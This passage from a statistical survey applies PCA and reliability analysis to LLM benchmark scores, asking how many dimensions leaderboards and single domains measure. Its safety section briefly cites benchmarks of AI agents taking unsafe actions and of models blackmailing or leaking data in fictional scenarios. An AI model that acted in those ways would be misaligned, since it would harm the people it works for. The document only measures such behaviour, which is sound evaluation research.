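A leaderboard can also have a higher effective rank than any of its domains. Suppose it has three domains of five benchmarks each, with correlations of 0.9 within a domain and 0.6 across domains. The largest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix is 1 + 4 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 = 10.6. Two more, of 1.6 each, come from differences between the domains, and the remaining twelve are 0.1 each. The participation ratio is 1.9 for the whole leaderboard. Within each domain, it is 1.2, and PC1 explains 92% of the variance.

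| Benchmarks analysed | PC1 | Participation ratio | 90% rule | Eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, including 4 unrelated ones | 81% | 1.51 | 5 | 1 |
| the 4 unrelated ones alone | 25% | 4.00 | 4 | 0 |
| 40, including a separate cluster of 4 | 81% | 1.49 | 2 | 2 |
| the cluster of 4 alone | 92.5% | 1.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 15, in three domains | 71% | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| one of the three domains alone | 92% | 1.18 | 1 | 1 |

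Sha and Zhao found this second pattern in real scores. MMLU-Pro's 14 subject categories have a participation ratio of 1.1, while the six-benchmark leaderboard that includes MMLU-Pro has a ratio of 1.7. Both patterns can occur in the same leaderboard, so its participation ratio doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the ratio within a domain.

### What makes a domain easy to miss

Whether a leaderboard can hide a higher-rank domain depends mostly on how many of its benchmarks belong to that domain. If 10 of the 40 benchmarks were uncorrelated with all the others, the leaderboard's participation ratio would be 2.1, and with 20 it would be 4.6. A leaderboard can therefore look low-rank when a domain with many dimensions makes up a tenth of it, but not when that domain makes up half.

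A low-rank leaderboard can hide a higher-rank domain only if the domain's benchmarks also load weakly on the general factor. Suppose each of the four benchmarks loads 0.5 on that factor and is otherwise independent. They then correlate at 0.25 with one another, and their participation ratio is 3.4. With loadings of 0.8, they correlate at 0.64 and the ratio falls to 1.8, so the domain looks low-rank as well, even though 36% of each benchmark's variance is unrelated to any other benchmark.

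Safety benchmarks are plausible candidates. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions as agents. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and the models' ratings on LMArena, where users choose between pairs of answers. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that the common factor leaves much of the variance unexplained in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA also had the poorest fit when Wang regressed each of 12 benchmarks on the first five components.

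In the matrix compiled by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, a safety benchmark and a test of factual grounding are among the five benchmarks with the lowest loadings on PC1. All 133 benchmarks load on PC1 with the same sign, but these loadings come from the table completed at rank 2, and the completion may have created some of that agreement. The shared sign is therefore only tentative evidence that no domain is unrelated to the general factor.

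In a standardised table, a domain's weight is its share of the benchmarks. A leaderboard with twenty mathematics benchmarks and two on safety gives mathematics ten times the weight of safety, regardless of what its users care about. An analyst can rescale the columns so that each domain has the same total variance. In the 40-benchmark example, giving the four unrelated benchmarks the same total weight as the other 36 raises the participation ratio from 1.5 to 3.8.

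Reporting the median error can also hide a domain. Suppose scores on each of the 40 benchmarks have a standard deviation of 15 points, and an analyst predicts each hidden score from the model's other scores. The median error is about 3.2 points on the 36 related benchmarks. Adding the four unrelated ones raises it only to 3.5, although their own median error is about 10 points, no better than guessing the average. The root-mean-square error rises more, from 4.8 to 6.6 points, and the four benchmarks account for just over half of the total squared error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose medians because a few large misses would dominate a mean. That is sensible for describing a typical prediction, but large misses are also how a poorly predicted domain would show up in the data.

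### Checking a domain directly

One check is to run PCA on the domain's columns alone and use parallel analysis to compare the result with random data. Four independent dimensions look like the random baseline, so parallel analysis would keep no components for the four unrelated benchmarks. This means that the benchmarks share no dimension and one number cannot describe them, but the result is easy to misread as a sign of low rank.

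*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a result of this kind for a small set of agent-safety benchmarks and capability measures. When ranks replaced scores, PC1 explained 40.8% of the variance and parallel analysis retained no factors. The table was small enough for chance to matter. Shuffling each column separately, which removes any real correlation between columns, still gave a median first eigenvalue of 1.71, whereas it would be 1 with unlimited models.

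A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), did find shared dimensions. It estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. Parallel analysis kept three factors, or two in its PCA version. The paper names the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and the first two were almost uncorrelated. Because all eight benchmarks concern safety, the analysis does not show whether one of these factors is the general factor of a wider leaderboard.

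An analyst can settle that by regressing each benchmark in the domain on the leaderboard's PC1, which removes the general factor, and then running PCA on the residuals. For the four benchmarks with loadings of 0.8, the residuals are uncorrelated, and the participation ratio rises from 1.8 to nearly 4. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) suggest this step in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* for their own data, which cover 53 models and 56 benchmarks.

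Removing PC1 can also distort the result, because PC1 includes some domain-specific variance. In the example with three domains, suppose general ability accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, domain ability for 30% and noise for 10%. Removing PC1 then removes 71% of the variance, more than the 60% due to general ability. As a result, the residuals of different domains correlate at −0.36 even though the domain abilities are independent, and the three domain abilities appear as only two components. Computing PC1 from benchmarks outside the domain avoids most of this distortion but leaves some of the general factor in the residuals.

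Another option is to fit the general and specific factors together. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography*, using question-level results from more than 4,000 LLMs on the six-benchmark leaderboard. On held-out answers, a general factor alone reached an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a factor for each benchmark raised it to 0.95. Extra factors make the statistical model more flexible, so Hardy and colleagues refitted it with questions randomly assigned to benchmarks.

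An analyst can apply the same control to a domain by comparing its participation ratio with those of random groups of the same number of benchmarks from the same leaderboard. In the 40-benchmark example, about two thirds of random groups of four would have a ratio of 1.2, compared with 4 for the domain.

The most practical check is to calculate prediction error separately for each domain. If the global components predict a domain's held-out scores no better than the benchmark averages do, they miss whatever that domain measures. If a model's other scores in the domain then improve the prediction, the domain has a shared dimension of its own.

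Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a related experiment on 43 benchmarks, hiding all other benchmarks in the same category as the target. This did not reliably change prediction error. However, a rank-2 correction could not have made much use of a dimension that only a few benchmarks share, even with the category visible, so the result doesn't rule out category-specific dimensions. Repeating the experiment with an added factor for each category would be a better test.

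When Smola chose a few benchmarks to predict the rest but ignored one group, such as one type of text-embedding task, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than a random selection did.

### Independent dimensions or independent noise?

Four benchmarks that measure nothing reliably would also be uncorrelated, with a participation ratio of 4. Neither PCA nor factor analysis can distinguish this noise from separate abilities if the only data is a single table of averages. Repeated measurement can, because a model's unusual score on a benchmark reflects something stable if it recurs on a second run or a fresh set of questions.

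A benchmark's reliability is the correlation, across models, between two equivalent measurements with it. One way to estimate it is to split the questions into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Each half is noisier than the full benchmark because it has fewer questions, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the half-test correlation h into a full-test reliability of 2h/(1 + h). A half-test correlation of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.4, and one of 0.82 gives 0.9.

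Noise limits how strongly two benchmarks can correlate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a measure with reliability 0.40, which cannot correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfectly reliable one. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

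Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.3, which gives a participation ratio of 3.1. If each has a reliability of 0.9, correcting for measurement error raises the correlations to 0.33 and lowers the ratio to 3.0, so the dimensions are mostly real. With a reliability of 0.4, the corrected correlations are 0.75 and the ratio is 1.5, so most of the apparent dimensions are noise.

The number of questions gives a rough idea of which case is more likely. On a 30-question test with an average score of 50%, sampling error is about 9 points. If true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the reliability is 225/(225 + 83), or 0.73. Four such tests of a single ability would have a participation ratio of 1.5, so question sampling alone would not make them look four-dimensional. But among closely matched models with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the reliability would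 be 0.23 and the participation ratio 3.4.

The corrected correlation is uncertain when reliability is low. With 50 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.53. Dividing by 0.4 widens the interval to about 0.06 to 1.3, which runs from almost no correlation to a perfect one and includes impossible values above 1.

It also assumes that errors in the two scores are independent, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) show in *The Illusion of Robustness* how much shared errors can matter. They compared a model's uncertainty about a question with how much its accuracy changed when irrelevant text preceded the question. The correlation was as high as 0.66 when both quantities came from the same trials, but only 0.21 when they came from separate trials.

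To test whether BigCodeBench's components are stable, Sha and Zhao split the models, instead of the questions, into halves 50 times. Of the eight or nine components that exceed chance, only PC1 clearly recurred in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.86. PC2 was borderline at 0.69, and the rest were below 0.5. This test can be too strict, though. The four unrelated benchmarks have equal eigenvalues, so each half would produce a different rotation of the same four dimensions, and none of the components would seem to recur.

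Testing predictions on held-out questions avoids this problem. Desai and colleagues predicted hidden answers for pairs of benchmarks, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If a benchmark's scores were pure noise, a separate ability would not help predict its hidden answers. For pairs with the same label, such as reasoning, separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The safety gain is small but suggests that some of the disagreement between safety benchmarks is reproducible. The largest gain, 0.062, was between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Those scores are strongly inversely related, which the shared-ability model cannot represent, so PCA might still find a single dimension on which they have opposite signs.

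Reproducible differences between models can still come from how the models were measured. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark cut off a model's output at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 gave no answer before its first line break, and fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. The fault would recur on every run and in both halves of the questions, so a reliability correction would treat the resulting score gap as a real difference between models.

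An LLM that grades answers can have a similar effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that with a single LLM judge, adding questions cannot raise reliability above a ceiling, because the judge's preferences do not average out. For MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the estimated chance that this ceiling reaches the conventional standard of 0.8 was 0.0%. If the same judge grades both halves of a test, its preferences affect both and inflate the split-half reliability.

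Desai and colleagues found signs of this across benchmarks. Benchmarks graded by an LLM tended to correlate with one another. Whether an LLM graded both benchmarks in a pair predicted their correlation better than whether both were meant to measure the same concept. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with the LLM-graded refusal tests. A domain that mixes the two formats can therefore gain a dimension that reflects the grading. An analyst can test for this by grading the same answers with a different judge, or asking the same questions in another format, and seeing whether the dimension remains.

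## What does PCA show within a single domain?

No study appears to have taken one large score matrix, split it by category and run PCA on each part with the same models and the same rule for counting components. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a matrix that assigns every benchmark a category, but it is too sparse for this analysis because a pair of benchmarks often has only 5 to 12 models in common. The evidence within domains therefore comes from separate studies, which differ in their models, counting rules and definitions of a domain.

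Most of these studies analyse the subtests of a single benchmark, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, rather than several benchmarks on one topic. Subtests of one benchmark usually share a question format and a scoring method, so their scores can look low-rank even if scores across the wider domain are not. In the results below, scores are mostly close to one-dimensional when the subtests differ only in topic, and tend to have more dimensions when the subtests involve different tasks.

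### Knowledge

The largest analysis is Smola's PCA of MMLU, which covers 5,452 models with no missing scores. It needed two components to explain 90% of the variance. Sha and Zhao found a participation ratio of 1.1 for the subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

That ratio also bounds PC1's share of the variance. The squared variance shares sum to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. This sum is at least the square of PC1's share and at most the share itself, so PC1 must hold between about 91% and 95% of the variance. MMLU-Pro would therefore need only one component under the 90% rule.

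*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows which subjects depart from the common ranking. It uses the answers of 4,272 models on 56 MMLU subjects, excluding "miscellaneous". The median correlation between two subjects' scores is 0.916. If every pair correlated at that level, PC1 would explain 92% of the variance and one component would be enough here too. But some pairs correlate as weakly as 0.489, which is probably why Smola's table needs a second component.

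Xie and colleagues then fitted a model that gives each LLM a general ability and a separate ability in every subject. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly the fit pulls the subject abilities towards the general one. For each subject, they report the sine of the angle between the LLMs' abilities in it and their general abilities. If the two correlate at r, the sine is √(1 − r²), so its square is the share of the variance in the subject abilities that general ability doesn't explain.

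This share is about 1% for the median subject. It is below 2% for clinical knowledge, anatomy, medical genetics and professional medicine, so medical knowledge barely separates from general knowledge in these data. It rises to 14% for high school mathematics, 18% for high school physics, 29% for abstract algebra and 56% for college mathematics. It is also high for two subjects with little mathematics, "moral scenarios" (32%) and "global facts" (33%). The average over all 56 subjects is about 5%, and more than half of that comes from college mathematics, abstract algebra, moral scenarios and global facts. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the fit shrinks differences between subjects.

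Xie and colleagues also ran a PCA, in which PC1 explains 37.6% of the variance and PC2 17.0%. These figures are much lower than Smola's but not comparable with them, because Xie and colleagues used estimated ability vectors instead of raw scores and treated each subject, not each model, as a data point. PCA first subtracts the average subject, which removes nearly all of the general ability. PC1 therefore explains 37.6% of the 5% or so that remains, or about 2% of the total. Mathematics and physics subjects lie farthest from the main cluster along this component, which Xie and colleagues interpret as quantitative specialisation.

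Guessing could explain part of this. On most questions in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, more than half of the models answer incorrectly, and scores near chance are noisy. But independent noise would shift each subject's scores separately, and four mathematics and physics subjects shift in the same direction, so they probably share something beyond general ability.

The quantitative dimension may be specific to this set of models. About 98% of the models are community variants of a few base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters. If many developers fine-tuned their variants on the same mathematics data, that alone could produce the dimension.

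A dimension this small can still matter for individual models. When Xie and colleagues forced all 56 subjects to share one ordering of the models, 271 models dropped by more than 1,000 places. This fit gave no weight to 30% of the questions, up from 20%, and the models that dropped had done especially well on such questions.

### Mathematics, science and coding

Sha and Zhao provide most of the other subtest results. The table compares their participation ratios with the value that the earlier formula, TN/(T + N), gives for unrelated subtests in a score matrix of the same size.

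| Benchmark | Subtests × models | Ratio if unrelated | Participation ratio | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 × 188 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 88.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 × 188 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 83.3% |
| EvalPlus (short programs) | 4 × 125 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 90.8% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 3 × 3,098 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 91.1% |
| AgentBench (acting as an agent) | 5 × 25 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 60.0% |
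| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3 × 188 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 49.4% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 24 × 188 | 21.3 | 4.4 | 41.8% |

The ratios are approximate. For seven of their 22 benchmarks, Sha and Zhao converted continuous scores into passes and fails at a threshold of 0.5, and moving the threshold changes the ratio by a factor of up to 2.5. Subtest averages are continuous, so the choice of threshold probably affects several rows of the table.

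MATH is the most informative of the low results. Its seven subtests cover areas such as algebra, geometry and number theory, so the ratio could have been close to 7, but it is 1.3. PC1 explains just under 90% of the variance, so the 90% rule would give two components. However, MATH contains only competition problems with short final answers, and a table that also included proof writing or research problems might have more dimensions.

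GPQA is much weaker evidence, both because three subtests limit the ratio to 3 and because its question sets are nested. The 198 "diamond" questions are part of a main set of 448, which is part of an extended set of 546. The Open LLM Leaderboard scores models on all three sets, which are presumably Sha and Zhao's three subtests.

If every model guessed at random on every question, scores on two nested sets would still correlate because the sets share questions. The expected correlation is the square root of the ratio of the smaller set's size to the larger's, which is 0.66 for GPQA's diamond and main sets, 0.91 for main and extended, and 0.60 for diamond and extended. With these correlations, the participation ratio would be 1.44 and PC1 would explain 82% of the variance, almost exactly what Sha and Zhao found. Their GPQA result is therefore no evidence on whether physics, chemistry and biology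 are separate abilities.

EvalPlus probably has a similar problem. It scores models on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, using both the original tests and a stricter set for each. A program that passes the stricter tests also passes the original ones, so the four scores provide little more information than two would. The ratio of 1.2 suggests that HumanEval and MBPP rank models similarly, but both consist of short, self-contained functions. Evidence about coding as a whole has to come from more varied tasks, and most of that evidence concerns individual test items, which the next part covers.

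### Suites with more varied tasks

MuSR has the same number of subtests as GPQA but a much higher ratio. Because there are only three components, its ratio and PC1 share imply that PC2 explains about 40% of the variance, nearly as much as PC1, and PC3 about 10%. MuSR's subtests are murder mysteries, questions about where characters think an object is, and assigning people to tasks. Although all three are classed as multi-step reasoning, a model can apparently be good at one and poor at another. Some of the variance on PC2 could be noise, since each subtest has only about 250 questions, which gives a sampling error of around 3 points.

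BBH's 24 tasks have a ratio of 4.4. They range from following logical rules to understanding sarcasm, so "reasoning" again describes them only loosely. AgentBench's ratio of 2.2 is based on only 25 models.

Smola counts two components for MMLU and six for MTEB, the set of text-embedding tasks. This comparison is cleaner because both counts use the same rule on tables of almost equal width. MMLU subjects differ in topic but always have the model pick one of four answers, whereas MTEB tasks require different operations, such as finding relevant documents or sorting texts into groups. The tables also differ in that MTEB has only 263 models, is missing 23% of its scores, and covers embedding models, which are a different kind of system. Still, topic can't easily explain a gap this large, since MMLU already ranges from law to physics.

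Function calling is another example. When Sha and Zhao averaged BFCL questions by category, PC2 explained 26% of the variance, but its share fell sharply when they analysed individual questions.

The widest table for agents is in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 54 benchmarks. Each of its 16 rows is a combination of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and lets it act over many steps. On a logit scale, PC1 explains 67.1% of the variance, PC2 explains 10.1%, and every other component explains less than 6%. The paper calls the table effectively rank-2, with one dimension for the model's capability and one for the harness.

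A comparison with random noise supports that count. The 14 components after PC1 together hold 32.9% of the variance. If this were all noise spread evenly over the benchmarks, the largest of them would hold about 5%, according to the Marchenko–Pastur formula. PC2 holds twice that, and the later components are about as large as noise would make them. However, with only 16 rows, a third dimension that affected just a few benchmarks would be very hard to detect.

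In the eight rows that use the same harness, PC1's share rises to 73.7%. So part of the variation in agent scores comes from the choice of harness rather than the model's training, and a leaderboard that mixes harnesses will appear to measure more dimensions of ability than it does.

### Cybersecurity

Berriche and colleagues report a PC1 share of 95.25%, which mostly reflects that the same tasks tend to be hard across models, as explained earlier. Their published scores also allow the reverse PCA, with tasks as variables and models as observations.

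Four of the benchmarks in the audit, MMLU-CS, SecEval, SECURE and CTI-Bench, together have eight tasks with at least 100 questions each. On the scores after Berriche and colleagues standardised prompts and marking, PC1 explains about 70% of the variance and PC2 about 16%. The participation ratio is 1.9, compared with about 4.4 expected for eight unrelated tasks and ten models. The tasks share a strong general dimension, but it explains far less than 95% of the variance. With only ten models, noise alone could produce a PC2 this large, so we cannot tell from these data whether a second dimension exists.

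The correlations behind these figures vary widely. Two of the SECURE tasks correlate at 0.97 with each other and at 0.93 or more with CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. CTI-Bench's root-cause task, in which models match a described vulnerability to the type of software weakness behind it, has an average correlation of only 0.39 with the other seven tasks.

One reason is RedSage-Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model specialised for cybersecurity. It scored highest on the root-cause task, with 75.7%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 75.4%. But on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions it scored 65.2%, against Sonnet's 84.1%. Specialised training can evidently raise one security skill well above a model's general level. A table with more specialised models would make it easier to establish a dimension for that skill.

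Berriche and colleagues also compared all 253 pairs of tasks and found that tasks with more similar content tend to rank the models more similarly (correlation 0.52). If cybersecurity had only one dimension and every task measured it equally well, content would make no difference. This suggests that there are narrower skills within the domain, though tasks with similar content may also share a format.

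### Safety

Among the domains here, safety has the strongest evidence for several dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors across eight benchmarks. The benchmarks that load on each factor help show what it measures.

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, lie at one end of the refusal factor. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, lies at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. The negative correlations make sense because a very cautious model refuses both kinds of request. Averaging the two kinds of score would therefore cancel out much of what this factor measures.

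The other two factors are based on two benchmarks each. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer make up the truthfulness factor, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58, make up the contextual harm factor. The name "contextual harm" is an odd fit for AdvBench, which, like HarmBench, tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

The three factors may instead reflect differences in scoring method. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use an LLM judge, the two on the truthfulness factor use smaller trained scoring models, and the two on the contextual-harm factor use string matching. With only eight benchmarks, this match between factors and scoring methods could be a coincidence, but the data cannot separate the two explanations. The refusal and contextual-harm factors correlate at 0.65, so changing the scoring method might be enough to merge them.

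*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. The title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper correlated safety scores with training compute and with a general capability component, which explained around 70% of performance across benchmarks. Desai and colleagues, whose own study covers 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, summarize the paper as finding that many safety benchmarks follow capability closely.

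The table lists more recent results. The first five rows come from Desai and colleagues and the last three from *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which tested about 20 models.

| Safety measure | Relation to capability |
|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy (bias) | closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks |
| DecodingTrust-Fair (bias) | closer to knowledge benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, with a negative sign |
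| Ethics benchmarks | correlate more with capability benchmarks than with one another |
| Privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks | strong negative correlation |
| OR-Bench (over-refusal) | much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to any capability group tested |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.71 with MMLU, 0.49 with GPQA |
| R-Judge, specificity | 0.16 with MMLU, 0.07 with GPQA |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 with the average of MMLU and GPQA |

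A benchmark that correlates negatively with capability follows it just as much as one that correlates positively. PCA would give the first benchmark a negative loading on the general factor, and reversing its scores would change only the sign of that loading.

The questions explain some of these results. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, so better reasoning raises the score even if bias has not changed. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that models that know more about real income gaps may show larger differences,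 and so score worse.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records a model recognises as harmless, while balanced accuracy also counts the unsafe records it catches. Both are calculated from the same answers, but only balanced accuracy clearly correlates with capability.

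These correlations are uncertain because the groups of models are small. Among the first nine models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85, high enough to class specificity as a measure of capability. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

### Do domain labels match the scores?

If domains are real dimensions, benchmarks from the same domain should correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks from other domains. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they rank models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI's page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15 and swaps the two medians at one point, but its main summary and argument are consistent with 0.79 being the within-category median.

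A simple model helps interpret this gap. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, an ability specific to the category and a remainder unique to the benchmark, all independent and weighted the same way in every benchmark. The correlation between benchmarks in different categories then equals the share of variance due to general ability, and the correlation between benchmarks in the same category equals that share plus the share due to the category ability. By this estimate, general ability accounts for 68% of the variance in a typical benchmark, the category ability for 11%, and the benchmark's own content and noise for the remaining 21%.

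On these figures, PC1 would explain 83% of the variance in five benchmarks from one category and 74% in five benchmarks from five different categories. About 86% of what benchmarks in a category share is general ability, so a large PC1 within mathematics is mostly the same dimension as a large PC1 within coding. A large PC1 within mathematics shows that scores on mathematics benchmarks are correlated, but not that mathematical ability is separate from other abilities.

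The estimates depend on which models are in the data. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart in age rank the same way on almost any test, which raises both correlations and limits how much difference categories can make.

Desai and colleagues tested all their benchmarks on the same set of models, and the capability labels matter even less in their data. Except for summarisation, rankings from two capability benchmarks with different labels often correlate as strongly as rankings from two with the same label.

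Their question-level test, described earlier, gives a similar result for knowledge and reasoning. Allowing separate abilities raises AUC by an average of 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks, 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for one of each. So reasoning benchmarks resemble knowledge benchmarks slightly more than they resemble each other. The knowledge benchmarks form a fairly uniform group and the reasoning benchmarks do not, which fits the high ratios for MuSR and BBH.

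When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the other benchmarks in the target's category, prediction error did not change significantly (p = 0.83 for percentage error and p = 0.73 for error in points), which also gives the category labels little support. Predictions did get worse when they hid every benchmark whose scores correlated at 0.85 or more with the target's, whatever its category (p < 0.001 on both measures).

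The useful neighbours are evidently benchmarks with similar scores, many of them in other categories. For example, SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, correlates strongly with the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH-500. The comparison is somewhat uneven because hiding the most correlated benchmarks removes the best predictors by design, while hiding a category removes both good and bad ones. The category test shows that this predictor can work without category labels, but a rank-2 method could miss smaller dimensions within categories.

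Several bias benchmarks have separate versions for race and gender, so Desai and colleagues could compare how the type of bias and the design of the test affect model rankings. They found that the race and gender versions of one test rank models more similarly than two different tests of the same bias do. This is the opposite of what we would expect if "gender bias" were a consistent property of a model.

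The dimensions PCA finds in a domain can therefore depend heavily on the format of its tests. A PCA of four mathematics benchmarks that all ask for a short final answer may find one dimension because of the shared format, and adding a benchmark of written proofs could produce a second because its format differs. To separate the effects of topic and format, an analyst needs to test each topic in several formats and use each format for several topics. Psychologists have used this design since Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed it in 1959, but few collections of LLM benchmarks come close to it.

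## Does the answer change when single test items are analysed?

The number of dimensions usually rises when analysts replace benchmark averages with results on single questions or tasks. BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that use common software libraries, would be one column in a leaderboard, but its participation ratio (an estimate of the number of dimensions) is 29 when each task has its own column. Most of that increase comes from noise in single pass/fail results, and after corrections the estimate falls to between two and eight.

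### What averaging removes

PC1 can explain a small share of the variance in single tasks even if they all measure one ability. Whether a model passes one task depends partly on quirks of that task, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unusual test case. Averaging over many tasks cancels most of these. If every pair of tasks correlates at r, the average of J tasks has a reliability of Jr/(1 + (J − 1)r). With 1,140 tasks and r = 0.165, the reliability is 0.996, so the average measures the shared ability almost perfectly. In a PCA of the single tasks, PC1 explains only about 17% of the variance because the quirks are still in the data.

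Averaging also hides real differences between models. A model that passes 80% of one half of a benchmark and 40% of the other gets the same 60% as a model with the reverse results. Only item-level data can show whether the two halves require different abilities.

### Counting dimensions from passes and failures

Sha and Zhao put the results in a matrix with one row per task and one column per model, where 1 is a pass and 0 a failure. They subtract each task's pass rate from its row and compute the participation ratio from the singular values. The table shows five of their benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The last column, added here, helps to interpret the ratios.

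| Benchmark | Tasks × models | Participation ratio | With tetrachoric correction | PC1 | 1/(PC1 share)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | about 16 | 16.5% | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | about 4 | 34.4% | 8.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | about 4 | 36.4% | 7.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | about 3 | 37.0% | 7.3 |
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | about 1 | 81.0% | 1.5 |

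The last column gives the participation ratio each benchmark would have if the variance outside PC1 were spread over a very large number of tiny components. The actual ratios are not much lower, so the spread from 1.5 to 29 mostly reflects the size of PC1 and is weak evidence of how many other dimensions exist.

An approximation makes this more precise. For T tasks and N models,

1/(participation ratio) ≈ 1/T + q + 1/N,

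where q is the average squared correlation between different tasks that an unlimited number of models would show. If the tasks are unrelated, q is 0 and the formula reduces to the baseline TN/(T + N). For BigCodeBench, the observed ratio implies that q is about 0.027. The formula then predicts a ratio of 19.8 for a smaller table of 300 tasks and 50 models, and Sha and Zhao found 19.7 when they sampled tables of that size.

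If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.165, q would be 0.027. A single ability could produce such correlations, which would also give the ratio of 29 and a PC1 share close to the observed one. The raw ratio is therefore not evidence that BigCodeBench measures more than one ability.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For SWE-bench Verified, PC1 explains 34.4% of the variance in the main table but 50.5% in a later passage. If PC1 explains 50.5%, the participation ratio can be at most 1/0.505², or about 3.9, so this figure cannot come from the same analysis as the ratio of 7.9. It is consistent with the ratio of 3.8 that Sha and Zhao obtained by subtracting each model's average instead of each task's, so the discrepancy may come from a change of centring. For BFCL, the number of significant components is one in the text but three in the appendix.

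MMLU-Pro also has two ratios, 6.8 from 47 models and 20.8 from 118. Most of the difference probably comes from which models are in the two tables. Sha and Zhao suggest that more models reveal more dimensions, but by the formula above, going from 47 to 118 models of the same kind would raise the ratio only to about 7.4.

### Why pass/fail data inflate the count

Suppose each model has a continuous level of performance on a task and passes if that level exceeds a threshold. Recording only whether it passes discards information, which weakens correlations. If two tasks each have a 50% pass rate and the underlying levels correlate at ρ, the pass/fail results correlate at (2/π) arcsin ρ. For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.33. With many such tasks and many models, the participation ratio approaches 1/0.33² = 9, compared with 1/0.5² = 4 for the underlying levels.

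Unequal pass rates make the problem worse. Suppose 20% of models solve a hard task, 80% solve an easy one, and every model that solves the hard task also solves the easy one. The two tasks rank the models consistently, but their correlation is only 0.25.

The tetrachoric correlation estimates ρ from how often each of the four combinations of pass and fail occurs. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which applies it to pairs of models instead of pairs of tasks, explains that the correlation is high when disagreements are one-sided. In the example of the hard and easy tasks, all disagreements go one way, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1. Sha and Zhao find that using it roughly halves the participation ratio.

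Even the corrected ratio can exceed the number of abilities. In the example with ρ = 0.5, it is 4 for tasks that share one ability, because each task also has variance of its own. Sha and Zhao also tested the uncorrected ratio on simulated data with a known number of abilities, from 1 to 20. It ranked the datasets almost perfectly by number of abilities but overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors for datasets with few abilities.

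*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the correction assumes that the underlying levels are normally distributed, which researchers rarely check, and that the average tetrachoric correlation can be high even when the items measure several dimensions. With few models, the estimated correlations can also be inconsistent with one another, which gives the correlation matrix negative eigenvalues.

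### Extra components from a single ability

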